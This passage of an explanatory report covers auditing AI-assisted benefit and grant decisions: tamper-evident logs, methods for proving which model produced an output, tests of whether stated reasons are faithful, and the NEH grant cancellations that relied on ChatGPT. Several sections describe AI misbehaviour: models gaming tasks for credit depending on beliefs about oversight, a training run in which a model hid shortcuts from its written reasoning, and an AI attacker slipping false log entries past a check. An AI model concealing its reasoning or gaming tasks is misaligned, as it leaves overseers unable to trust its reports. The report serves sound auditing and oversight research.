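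Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, is more concerned with what each record is evidence of. The protocol has separate records for a decision, the instruction that followed, the action taken and the effect that somebody observed, so that a logged refusal does not pass for proof that a letter went out. It also grades records at three levels:

- *Core* means that the hashes agree with one another, which a forger can arrange by building a new chain.
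- *Authenticated* adds a signature from a key that the reviewer already accepts.
- *Witnessed* adds a recent signature on the latest hash by an independent party, which exposes any later attempt to cut the log short of that point.

All 54 commands in the release test succeeded. They tested correctness, and Abak has published no figures for speed or scale.

AIREP has had the most outside testing of the four. Joel Hillier of the company Certisyn independently wrote a program to check AIREP records, and it agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. According to the project's own ledger, the disagreement came from a mistake in the expected answers. Those answers came with the test package, so the test was not blind. Another outsider, Emek Can Doğru, wrote a program that produces records, but for an older version of the protocol. By mid-September 2026, nobody had shown that one outsider's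 program could read records made by another's.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) aims for a complete record by putting a gatekeeper between an AI agent and its tools. The tools accept requests only from the gatekeeper, so the agent cannot act without leaving an entry. The design combines a hash chain with Merkle roots and trusted timestamps, including "qualified" timestamps, which carry a presumption of integrity under EU law. The system is still being built, so Racioppi reports no measurements but sets testable targets, such as a log entry for every call even while parts of the system are crashing. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signatory. Even if Mandato meets all its targets, it will cover only what passes through the gatekeeper, so it will miss, for example, an official's telephone call.

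Given these results, overhead is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. The results are much weaker evidence that the designs would withstand a dishonest operator, because each author chose which attacks to test. Software in common use lags behind these designs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The study used a language model to assess each framework from its source code, and a model from another company also found none.

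### An intact log of false entries

A hash chain would preserve a false entry, such as the official's invented comparison of bank statements, just as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this using aider, a program that runs an AI coding agent and logs what the agent does. They added a hash chain to the log and made the program falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

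Careful reading was also a weak safeguard. The researchers made one inconspicuous change to each of 115 other logs and asked people and AI models to identify the altered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. The best AI model caught about half of the altered logs.

A second log did work. A separate program wrote it at the points where the agent software contacts the model and acts on its surroundings. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The second log also showed that another tool, SWE-agent, had omitted some of the model's requests from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, without any attempt to deceive.

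An AI attacker that knew the rules got 35 false entries past the method's original check by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the log. A small fix stopped this. The tests covered short programming tasks, and the researchers assumed that the operator running the second log was honest. To test that assumption, they obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, and every one matched the second log exactly.

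That last result is encouraging for the benefit office, because a company that rents out a model may already hold a copy of the model's inputs and outputs. If the council replaced the summary of Ms Hale's claim, the provider's copy would reveal the change. This safeguard doesn't work when the operator is also the provider, and it doesn't cover what the official did after reading the summary.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that before an action can go ahead, independent bodies must sign the facts about the outside world on which it depends. The tax authority might sign a statement of Ms Hale's income, tied to her claim number and valid for a few days. The council could not forge the figure or reuse it for another claimant. But the signature would still be valid if the tax records were wrong. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no measurements.

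### Permanent logs and the duty to erase

A log that nobody can alter may hold personal data that the law requires the council to delete. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addresses this conflict in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Under the guidelines, an organisation must erase personal data once the data has served its purpose and any required retention period has ended, and it cannot use the limits of its technology as an excuse. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, but the Board notes that the protective measures in them could be useful for any blockchain that holds personal data.

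The usual answer is to keep the personal data out of the log. The council would store Ms Hale's documents in an ordinary database and put only a value calculated from them in the chain. It could then delete the documents without breaking the chain.

A plain hash can expose a short entry such as a date of birth, because an outsider could guess the entry and confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. The EDPB still treats a salted hash as personal data. Once the organisation deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, provided the salt never leaked and the hash function remains unbroken.

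A "perfectly hiding" commitment protects the data better. Its published value is equally compatible with every possible content, so no future computer could work backwards from it. The Board considers this value useless for recovering or even recognising the original once the council has deleted the data and the opening key.

Encryption is another option, because destroying the key makes the stored text unreadable. In the Flight Recorder, a master key generates a key for each batch of events, and each batch key generates a key for each event in the batch. Deleting an event's key does not make its text permanently unreadable while the batch key survives, because the software can generate the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this kind of erasure satisfies data-protection law. That depends partly on whether the information left in the log, such as times and tool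 names, could still identify someone.

After the council deletes Ms Hale's documents and the opening key, the chain can still help to verify everybody else's entries, but hers lose their value as evidence because nobody can check what they contained. This is another reason to keep the documents until her time to appeal has run out. A council could also use data protection as a pretext for destroying an awkward file. This would be harder if it had to notify the regulator before each deletion and log the deletion as a new entry, with the date and legal ground.

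## Showing which model produced the recorded output

The software company's copy of Ms Hale's summary can't show which model produced it. The council pays for a named model, but the company may have run a cheaper one. A signed receipt wouldn't prove which model ran either, because the signature comes from the party under suspicion, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*.

The claim to verify is that a particular model produced the recorded output from a particular input, with particular settings. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes this as *y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *y* is the output and *x* is the prompt. *W* is the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The provider has fixed these by publishing a commitment to them. The *seed*, *r*, is a number from which the software derives its random choices. F is the procedure, including the number format and settings,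 that produces text from *W*, *x* and *r*.

A provider can change any of these without changing the advertised name. Song lists ways of saving money that a customer could not see in the text, such as running a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights with fewer bits each (*quantization*), dropping the earlier part of a long input, or reusing the answer to a similar request. A provider that shortened long files might have dropped the brother's letter before the model processed the file.

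Faults can have the same effect even when no one intends to cheat. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the software from choosing the most likely words. As a result, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Why the same prompt can give two answers

The obvious check is to run the prompt again and compare the new output with the recorded one. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one partly at random, favouring high scores. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance matters, and at zero the software always picks the top-scoring token. With the same *seed* (the starting value for the random number generator), the software makes the same random draws each time.

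Even a fixed seed or a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same text. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most of these models, round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

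The order depends on the chip, the software and other customers' requests. Servers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies batching as a common cause of differing answers. The arithmetic may be repeatable for a given batch, but a customer can't choose which batch a request joins.

Most of these differences are too small to affect the output, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. So if the regulator resubmits Ms Hale's file and the new summary mentions the loan, that alone doesn't show that the company used a different model in March.

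### Re-execution with a shared seed

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", tolerates small differences and looks for a pattern of large ones:

1. The provider and the reviewer agree on the model, number format, temperature and seed.
2. The provider generates the output and hands it over.
3. The reviewer feeds the prompt and the whole output through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. At each position, the copy scores the next token given what the provider actually wrote, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
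4. The reviewer adds the random numbers from the seed to the scores, which shows the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
5. The reviewer measures how far the provider's token fell short of that one.

The shortfall is (ℓ₁ + *T*·*g*₁) − (ℓ₂ + *T*·*g*₂), where ℓ is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature. Subscript 1 marks the reviewer's token and 2 the provider's. Suppose the recorded summary describes the brother's payments as "income", but the trusted copy would have produced "loan". Rounding could explain the difference between totals of 7.42 for "loan" and 7.41 for "income", but probably not the difference between 7.42 and 4.10.

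A single token is weak evidence, so the reviewer caps the largest shortfalls, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on several kinds of GPU.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three openly available models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (weights). More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. When the provider stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, the method detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits was harder to detect, typically taking 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because more than 95% of tokens can still match after a small change. On the largest model, the simple average could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the reviewer used the same setup as the provider, but not when the honest runs came from mixed hardware.

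A half-page summary is about 300 tokens long, so Ms Hale's lawyer might be able to detect a crude change from her file alone. A regulator looking for a subtler change would have to pool between four and seventeen summaries, and the verdict would apply to the whole batch, not to her summary in particular.

The provider must not be free to choose the seed, because it could then run the right model with many seeds, keep the summary it liked best and still pass. Solberg's design derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies. If a service doesn't let customers set a seed, a reviewer can send test prompts at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could then use the good model only for temperature-zero requests.

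They also tested a variant that compares compressed samples of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider has to save these samples as the model runs. The samples can't show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, pass it through the right model and record genuine values.

A stricter approach removes the numerical noise. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) fix everything that affects rounding, including the type of GPU, the driver, the software libraries and the order of the additions. The same request then gives exactly the same output, bit for bit, so a reviewer only has to compare hashes. They ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, and all 10,000 runs matched. Their custom routines kept 95–98% of the speed of the standard ones.

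None of the outputs matched between an H100 and the older A100. A mismatch is therefore informative only if the reviewer uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the original run. The council would have to record both in March, and someone would have to find the same hardware and software for the appeal. Hardware faults can also prevent outputs from repeating, as a defective memory chip did until the team turned on error correction.

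EigenAI also has a procedure for disputes. The company that runs the model puts down a deposit and publishes an encrypted copy of each request and output. If anyone challenges an output in time, a committee reruns the request and votes. The company loses its deposit if the committee finds a mismatch. One honest rerun is enough to detect a false output, but enforcing the penalty requires honest members to hold at least two-thirds of the voting power.

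A provider could enforce repeatability for some requests, such as benefit claims, and not for others, such as ordinary chat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a project that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, with overhead roughly proportional to their share of the traffic.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution requires the weights, which most commercial providers keep secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the provider convince a reviewer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model matching the published commitment produced the recorded output from the recorded prompt.

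The provider first commits to the weights. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so most systems rewrite the model in whole numbers and replace functions such as exponentials with tables. The provider runs the prompt, keeps the intermediate values and commits to them too. It then encodes the calculation as polynomials and must give their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation survives a check at a point chosen at random from *N* with probability at most *d*/*N*. In Solberg's system, *N* is about 2¹²⁴. The software derives the points by hashing the commitments, so the provider can't pick convenient ones and no reviewer has to be present.

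This used to take too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (the calculation behind a single token) of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days of committing and 18 of proving. Newer systems would take less time because they commit to a model once and prove many tokens together.

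*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes the job more manageable by proving each layer of the model separately and linking the proofs with a chain of commitments. The reviewer doesn't need to see the prompt or the weights, though the provider still sees the prompt. Wang's full measurements cover only very small models on an ordinary processor, where one block of layers took up to 94 seconds. Extrapolating to a GPU, Wang estimates about 14 minutes for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

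FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, handles a much larger model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. One H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes and covered roughly 16 million requests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at the rate above.

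This is still 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. A benefit office could supply that much computing, though a chatbot company with a billion users hardly could. The limit on input length is a bigger obstacle, because FlashProve accepts no more than 1,024 tokens and six months of bank statements would take many thousands.

Sable, also from November 2026, proves up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Its longest request took 398 seconds, which would cost about 28 cents at the same rate. The proof covers every token of the reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, whereas FlashProve's standard check covers one token. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits only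 models whose weights are already public.

*TensorCommitments*, by Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), takes far less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to the model's internal values, and the reviewer asks it to open a selection of them. This adds 0.97% to the provider's time on Llama 2 and 0.12% for the reviewer, who needs no GPU. The guarantee against a wrong output is statistical and depends on which values the reviewer asks for. The model must also be public, so a provider that keeps its model secret can't use the scheme.

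### The gap between the proved model and the served model

FlashProve and Sable prove the whole-number version of a model, which commercial services don't run. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every position. Solberg notes that FlashProve's model and the 16-bit original choose different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If 7% of choices differ independently, a 100-token reply matches throughout with probability 0.93¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so the lack of full matches is unsurprising. An honest provider that served the ordinary model could therefore rarely prove its replies under the exact rule, which requires every token to match. FlashProve also has a looser rule that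 allows some deviation, but passing it is weaker evidence of which model produced the reply.

Song, an independent researcher who did not work on FlashProve, designed FlashProve-Next to close this gap. The provider serves its ordinary model and records intermediate results. It later proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct to within the rounding error expected from the hardware. In tests on five models, the check wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks.

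Because of this tolerance, the check is designed by default to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation, weighted by the work involved, or half of the tokens are bad. Each random sample then has at least an even chance of landing on a bad one, so 105 samples all miss with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. But a provider that falsified 49% of the tokens in every reply would pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105 from each of three pools, which makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

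Song justifies the default by the kind of cheating it targets. A provider that wants to save money will usually replace or quantize the whole model, and either change affects most of the computation. Ms Hale is worried about small alterations, which Song expressly excludes. Changing "loan" to "income" in three places would save nobody any money but could make her lose the benefit.

FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. Its fastest prover took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it used a smaller sample, which gives a weaker guarantee. Song says the argument that this version reveals nothing it should hide is not yet complete.

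### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can report which software is running on them. The reviewer relies on this report instead of repeating the calculation or checking a proof of it:

1. As the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads.
2. The reviewer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't replay an old report.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hash and the number, using a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
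4. The reviewer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against that of the approved software.

EigenAI uses a similar sequence for disputes. A machine has to pass the check before it receives the keys to decrypt the disputed request.

The reviewer now knows what was running on the machine but not where Ms Hale's summary came from. To link the summary to what was running, the approved software must accept only weights with a known hash, and must sign each output together with hashes of the prompt, the settings and the weights. The signing key must never leave the protected part of the machine.

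Attestation adds little overhead because the model runs much as usual, and it works even when the weights are secret, but the reviewer has to trust the chip maker. Song lists three conditions for that trust: the maker's root keys stay secret, the chip's built-in software has no serious flaws, and nobody can extract secrets by measuring the chip's behaviour from outside. Someone who stole the right key could sign reports for software that never ran.

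Attestation is particularly weak against someone with physical access to the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's paper on secure computing with the H100 puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The provider often owns both the machine and the building it stands in, so attestation protects better against a remote intruder than against a determined provider. Running the model in a data centre the provider doesn't own would reduce this risk.

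Providers have so far pursued the technique mainly to protect themselves and their users. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to secure model weights and customers' data. In the scheme Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, a server releases keys only to machines that pass the check. An outside reviewer would also need the reports and a trustworthy list of approved hashes.

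### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the reviewer must hold | Extra cost | Use with a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR | Weights, seed, readable prompt and output | None for the provider; one pass through the model for the reviewer | Only if the provider shares the weights |
| EigenAI | The same, plus the same type of GPU and software | A small loss of speed, and a full rerun for each check | Only if the provider lets approved machines load the weights |
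| Sable | Commitment, seed, readable prompt and output | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time | No, because the proofs leak the weights |
| FlashProve | Commitment, readable prompt and output | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | Possible in principle, but no commercial service offers it |
| FlashProve-Next | Commitment, readable prompt and output | 450 seconds for a very small model | Designed for it, but still a prototype |
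| Attestation | Chip maker's certificate and hashes of the approved software and weights | Little | Yes, if the provider discloses the reports |

If the council used a model with public weights, DiFR would be the sensible choice. It needs no special hardware and costs the provider nothing, and the regulator could run it on a sample of cases. If the provider keeps the weights secret, attestation is closest to practical use, and the council could require it in the contract. FlashProve shows that a proof can hide the weights of a very large model at an acceptable cost, but it must handle longer files before a benefit office could use it.

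Needing access to the readable text is less of a problem for Ms Hale's lawyer, who can see her file, than for a researcher, who shouldn't see anyone's bank statements. NanoZK would help the researcher, who could receive a commitment to the prompt instead of the prompt itself.

According to noze, the best evidence a company can usually show an auditor is still a log, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not log requests by default. A council that may later want to check which model produced an output should turn such logs on and record the seed, temperature, software version and GPU type with each decision. These details take up a few hundred bytes, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them a year later.

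### What a successful check is worth

A valid proof ties the summary to a commitment, which is only a fingerprint of some numbers, so a company could commit to a bad model, run it faithfully and prove every output.

The proof becomes useful once somebody has examined the model behind the same commitment. A testing laboratory could submit 500 invented benefit claims, demand a proof with each answer, and publish the error rate alongside the commitment. If the proof for Ms Hale's summary refers to that commitment, the laboratory's results apply to the model that processed her file. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a workshop on verification discussed this use because a modified model would invalidate the earlier results. Anthropic also lists this use among the purposes of FlashProve.

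The laboratory has to test the exact version in service. Sable's version of one Qwen model chose the same token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests, so the loss may be small, but a council would still need results for the version it served. The subject of the tests also matters, because a good score in school mathematics doesn't show that a model can tell a loan from a wage. Only statistical tests on many claims could show whether the model treats groups of claimants alike.

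A service also includes more than the model's weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes the system card (a published safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Fable, which disclosed that the service would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier AI. A customer who checked only the model's name would not have noticed the change. Song's commitment covers hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, but it covers separate classifiers only if the provider commits to those too.

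The reviewer must also trust the checking software. Anthropic and its collaborators proved the security of FlashProve's protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. Their fast checker gave the same result as the Lean one on every test proof, which is reassuring, but the two could still differ on other proofs.

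A valid proof also doesn't rule out selective reporting. The council could request ten summaries of Ms Hale's file, with slightly different instructions each time, and keep only the harshest along with its valid proof. To catch this, the reviewer needs a complete list of requests from a source other than the council, such as the provider's billing records.

A proof does show what the model received. If the brother's letter was missing from the prompt, Ms Hale's lawyer could show that it had gone missing before the model ran. But the proof doesn't establish that the letter was honest. If the brother had invented the loan, a sound model could still summarise his letter accurately, and the proof would be valid. Nor does the proof establish that information the model looks up is true. Song expressly excludes the truth of results from outside tools, so if a wage database returned the earnings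 of a different Ms Hale, the proof would still be valid.

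## Whether the recorded reasons and human review are real

Even if the provider can prove which model wrote Ms Hale's summary, two statements in her file remain unchecked. The file gives her income as the reason for the refusal and names an official as the person who decided. An operator can record both statements and protect them with a hash chain even if neither is true.

### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

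A reason is *plausible* if someone who knows the facts and the rules would accept it as grounds for the decision. It is *faithful* if it produced the decision. "Income above the limit" is a plausible reason for refusing housing benefit, but it is faithful only if the income figure led to the refusal.

A single decision and its explanation can't show whether the recorded reason is the real one. A council could be using either of two models. An income model adds up a claimant's income and compares it with the limit. A postcode model has learned from old cases to recommend refusal in certain postcodes, and then records whatever ground most often went with a refusal. Ms Hale lives in one of those postcodes, and her brother's payments look like income, so both models produce identical summaries. Her lawyer can't tell from her file which kind of model the council uses.

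The lawyer can tell the two models apart by changing the file and running it again. If the lawyer deletes only the three £600 payments, the income model recommends paying the claim and the postcode model still recommends refusal. If the lawyer restores the payments and changes only the postcode, the income model recommends refusal and the postcode model recommends payment.

In practice, the model's output varies by chance, so the lawyer needs to run each version of the file many times. Refusal in 19 of 20 runs of the original and 3 of 20 runs of the edited file would be convincing, but one run of each would not. The edit must not leave contradictions, such as a bank balance that no longer adds up. A refusal may also rest on two grounds, each sufficient on its own. If Ms Hale's tenancy had expired too, deleting the payments would not reverse the refusal, even though her income was a genuine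 ground. The lawyer would have to correct both problems at once. The lawyer also needs the model version and instructions that the council used in March.

The same method can uncover influences missing from a model's stated reasons. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, varies the circumstances across many cases to study why models try to get credit for a task instead of doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was.

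*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, UCLA, Emory and the Mayo Clinic, reports a large test of this kind on language models that match patients to clinical trials. When a model ruled a patient ineligible, the researchers took the reasons it gave and had another model rewrite the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied. A further model discarded faulty rewrites. The original matcher then judged the new record, and the researchers calculated a flip rate:

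flip rate = cases in which the decision changed ÷ cases with a valid rewrite

If the stated reasons had produced the decisions, the rate would be close to 100%. It ranged from 26.6% to 65.0% across six combinations of matching method and model. Asking one matcher to list everything that would have to change for the patient to qualify raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. A patient who acted on such an explanation, for example by getting a missing test done, could easily be turned down again.

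The raw rates probably understate how faithful the reasons were. A clinician checked a sample of the rewritten records and judged only about 80% of them valid, so a perfectly faithful matcher might not have changed its decision in about a fifth of cases. Invalid rewrites would explain less than half of the gap for the weakest matcher. The tests used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so current rates may be better.

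### Training that hides the reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, if the operator keeps it, may mislead a reviewer who treats it as a true account of how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that illustrates this risk.

Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. In one training run, they accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have thought the model had improved greatly.

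Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A benefits model could go wrong in the same way. If a provider penalised every mention of a claimant's nationality, nationality might disappear from the reasoning but still affect the recommendations. A reviewer who is told that the reasoning never mentions nationality should therefore ask whether training ever penalised such mentions, and run the same claims with only the nationality changed. Google's account covers a single run, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

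### VERDICT and decisions derived from rules

An operator can avoid the problem by deriving the decision from stated conditions, so that the reason is the calculation itself. The clinical-trial researchers built a system called VERDICT that works this way:

1. A language model breaks a trial's entry criteria into small conditions, such as "the cancer is at stage IV", and links each one to the source text.
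2. The model looks for each condition in the patient's record. It marks the answer as observed, filled in under a written policy for missing information, or unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, derives the decision.
4. The solver also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.
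5. A language model puts the result into readable prose.

A version for housing benefit would have to record, as a separate entry, whether it counted the brother's payments as income or as a loan. Ms Hale's lawyer could change that entry to "loan" and run the solver again. If the claim then succeeded, the lawyer would know that the original entry had caused the refusal, without relying on anyone's explanation.

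VERDICT did not lose accuracy by working this way. Accuracy was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of eligible patients a system finds with the share of accepted patients who are eligible. On 363 patient-trial pairs with official judgements, VERDICT scored 0.828 using GPT-5-mini, and the best matcher that relied on language alone scored 0.776. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 0.800 and 0.704.

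VERDICT also followed instructions more reliably. Other matchers were given a written policy for handling missing information, but reached the decision the policy required in only 65–68% of cases. Applying the policy separately to each condition raised this to 71–81%. VERDICT's solver always applies the policy the same way once the conditions and evidence are in place.

One clinician compared anonymised explanations from VERDICT and two rivals. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against the first rival, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against the second, with two ties. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, since they come from one clinician and 32 comparisons.

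VERDICT guarantees that changing the facts the solver identifies will always reverse the decision, but only within the language model's translation of the text into conditions. If the model misreads the patient's record, the solver will reason correctly from a false fact. The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT, using GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the official judgements. Ten came from translation mistakes, while the largest group, 31 cases, came from different assumptions about information missing from the record. The patient records were synthetic and probably tidier than real ones.

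This form only works for decisions whose conditions somebody can state in advance and settle from the file. It suits income limits and age requirements, but not the scholarly merit of a research proposal or the honesty of Ms Hale's brother. An official could enter "letter credible: no" and let the solver work out the result, but that entry would then be the real decision, and the reason for it would be as hard to check as before. Even in the clinical trials, three of the 59 disagreements involved criteria that nobody could decide from the patient's chart.

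### The cancelled humanities grants

A US court case has produced an unusually detailed public record of an AI-assisted decision in which both the reasons and the human review were disputed. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Scholarly associations, authors and grant holders sued. McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, decided the case on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

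Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up in 2025 to cut spending, ran the selection. Neither had previous experience in government or in administering grants. NEH staff had already rated grants by how far they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the President had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

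The plaintiffs' list of court exhibits, published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), gives the number of descriptions submitted as 1,162. McMahon found that DOGE identified 1,057 grants, about 91% of that number, as DEI-related in this way and cancelled them on that basis alone. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057. The share ChatGPT flagged may be somewhat lower than 91%, because Fox also marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had rated a risk, and the 1,057 may include some of those.

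Many of the explanations weren't even plausible. ChatGPT flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws on the grounds that the edition would contribute to the understanding of Roman history and law. It flagged a project to digitise old Boston Pops concert tapes on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. A museum in North Carolina lost a grant for new heating and air conditioning. ChatGPT's explanation was that better conditions for the collection would help give "diverse audiences" access to it.

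The grant holders did not receive these explanations. One version of the cancellation letter, which McMahon reproduces, never mentions DEI. It says that the grant no longer serves the agency's priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the NEH is redirecting money to the President's agenda. McMahon found that DOGE had not examined whether recipients had complied with their terms. A grant holder could not have learned from the letter what Fox had asked ChatGPT.

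### Who decided

Each letter ended with the typed signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. He testified that he had been "the final decider", but the emails and other testimony contradicted this claim, which mattered because the law gives the chairman authority over grants.

McDonald said he had not typed the signature and that presumably "the people at DOGE" had. Fox admitted sending notices from an account outside the NEH. On 1 April, McDonald had written to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose listed explanation showed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation. McDonald did not know at the time that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he could not later say why only some grants had survived.

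Fox and Cavanaugh showed little sign of having reviewed ChatGPT's answers with any care. They read the descriptions in the spreadsheet but none of the grant applications, and Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the lists he sent to McDonald. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon observed that neither Fox nor the government had produced one example in which Fox read an explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

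The government argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the President's orders, and that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, finding that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters, but not to pay the grants immediately.

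Fox may still have agreed with many of ChatGPT's answers. When lawyers asked about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, he defended the DEI label by saying the film focused on "Jewish cultures" and on women's voices. His answer suggests that he did not simply defer to ChatGPT. It also helped the plaintiffs by showing that he endorsed the grounds the court found unconstitutional.

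### What the exhibits could and could not show

The official record the government first gave the court had 27 documents, all from the NEH, with nothing about the criteria for choosing grants or the use of AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. Anyone relying on the first set would not have known that ChatGPT was involved.

The later documents were strong evidence because they included the question, the descriptions and ChatGPT's raw answers. Outsiders could compare Fox's spreadsheets and see that he had copied the answers unchanged. The emails recorded McDonald's objection before a lawsuit gave anyone a reason to distort it. Getting this evidence required a court that could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but it didn't require cryptography.

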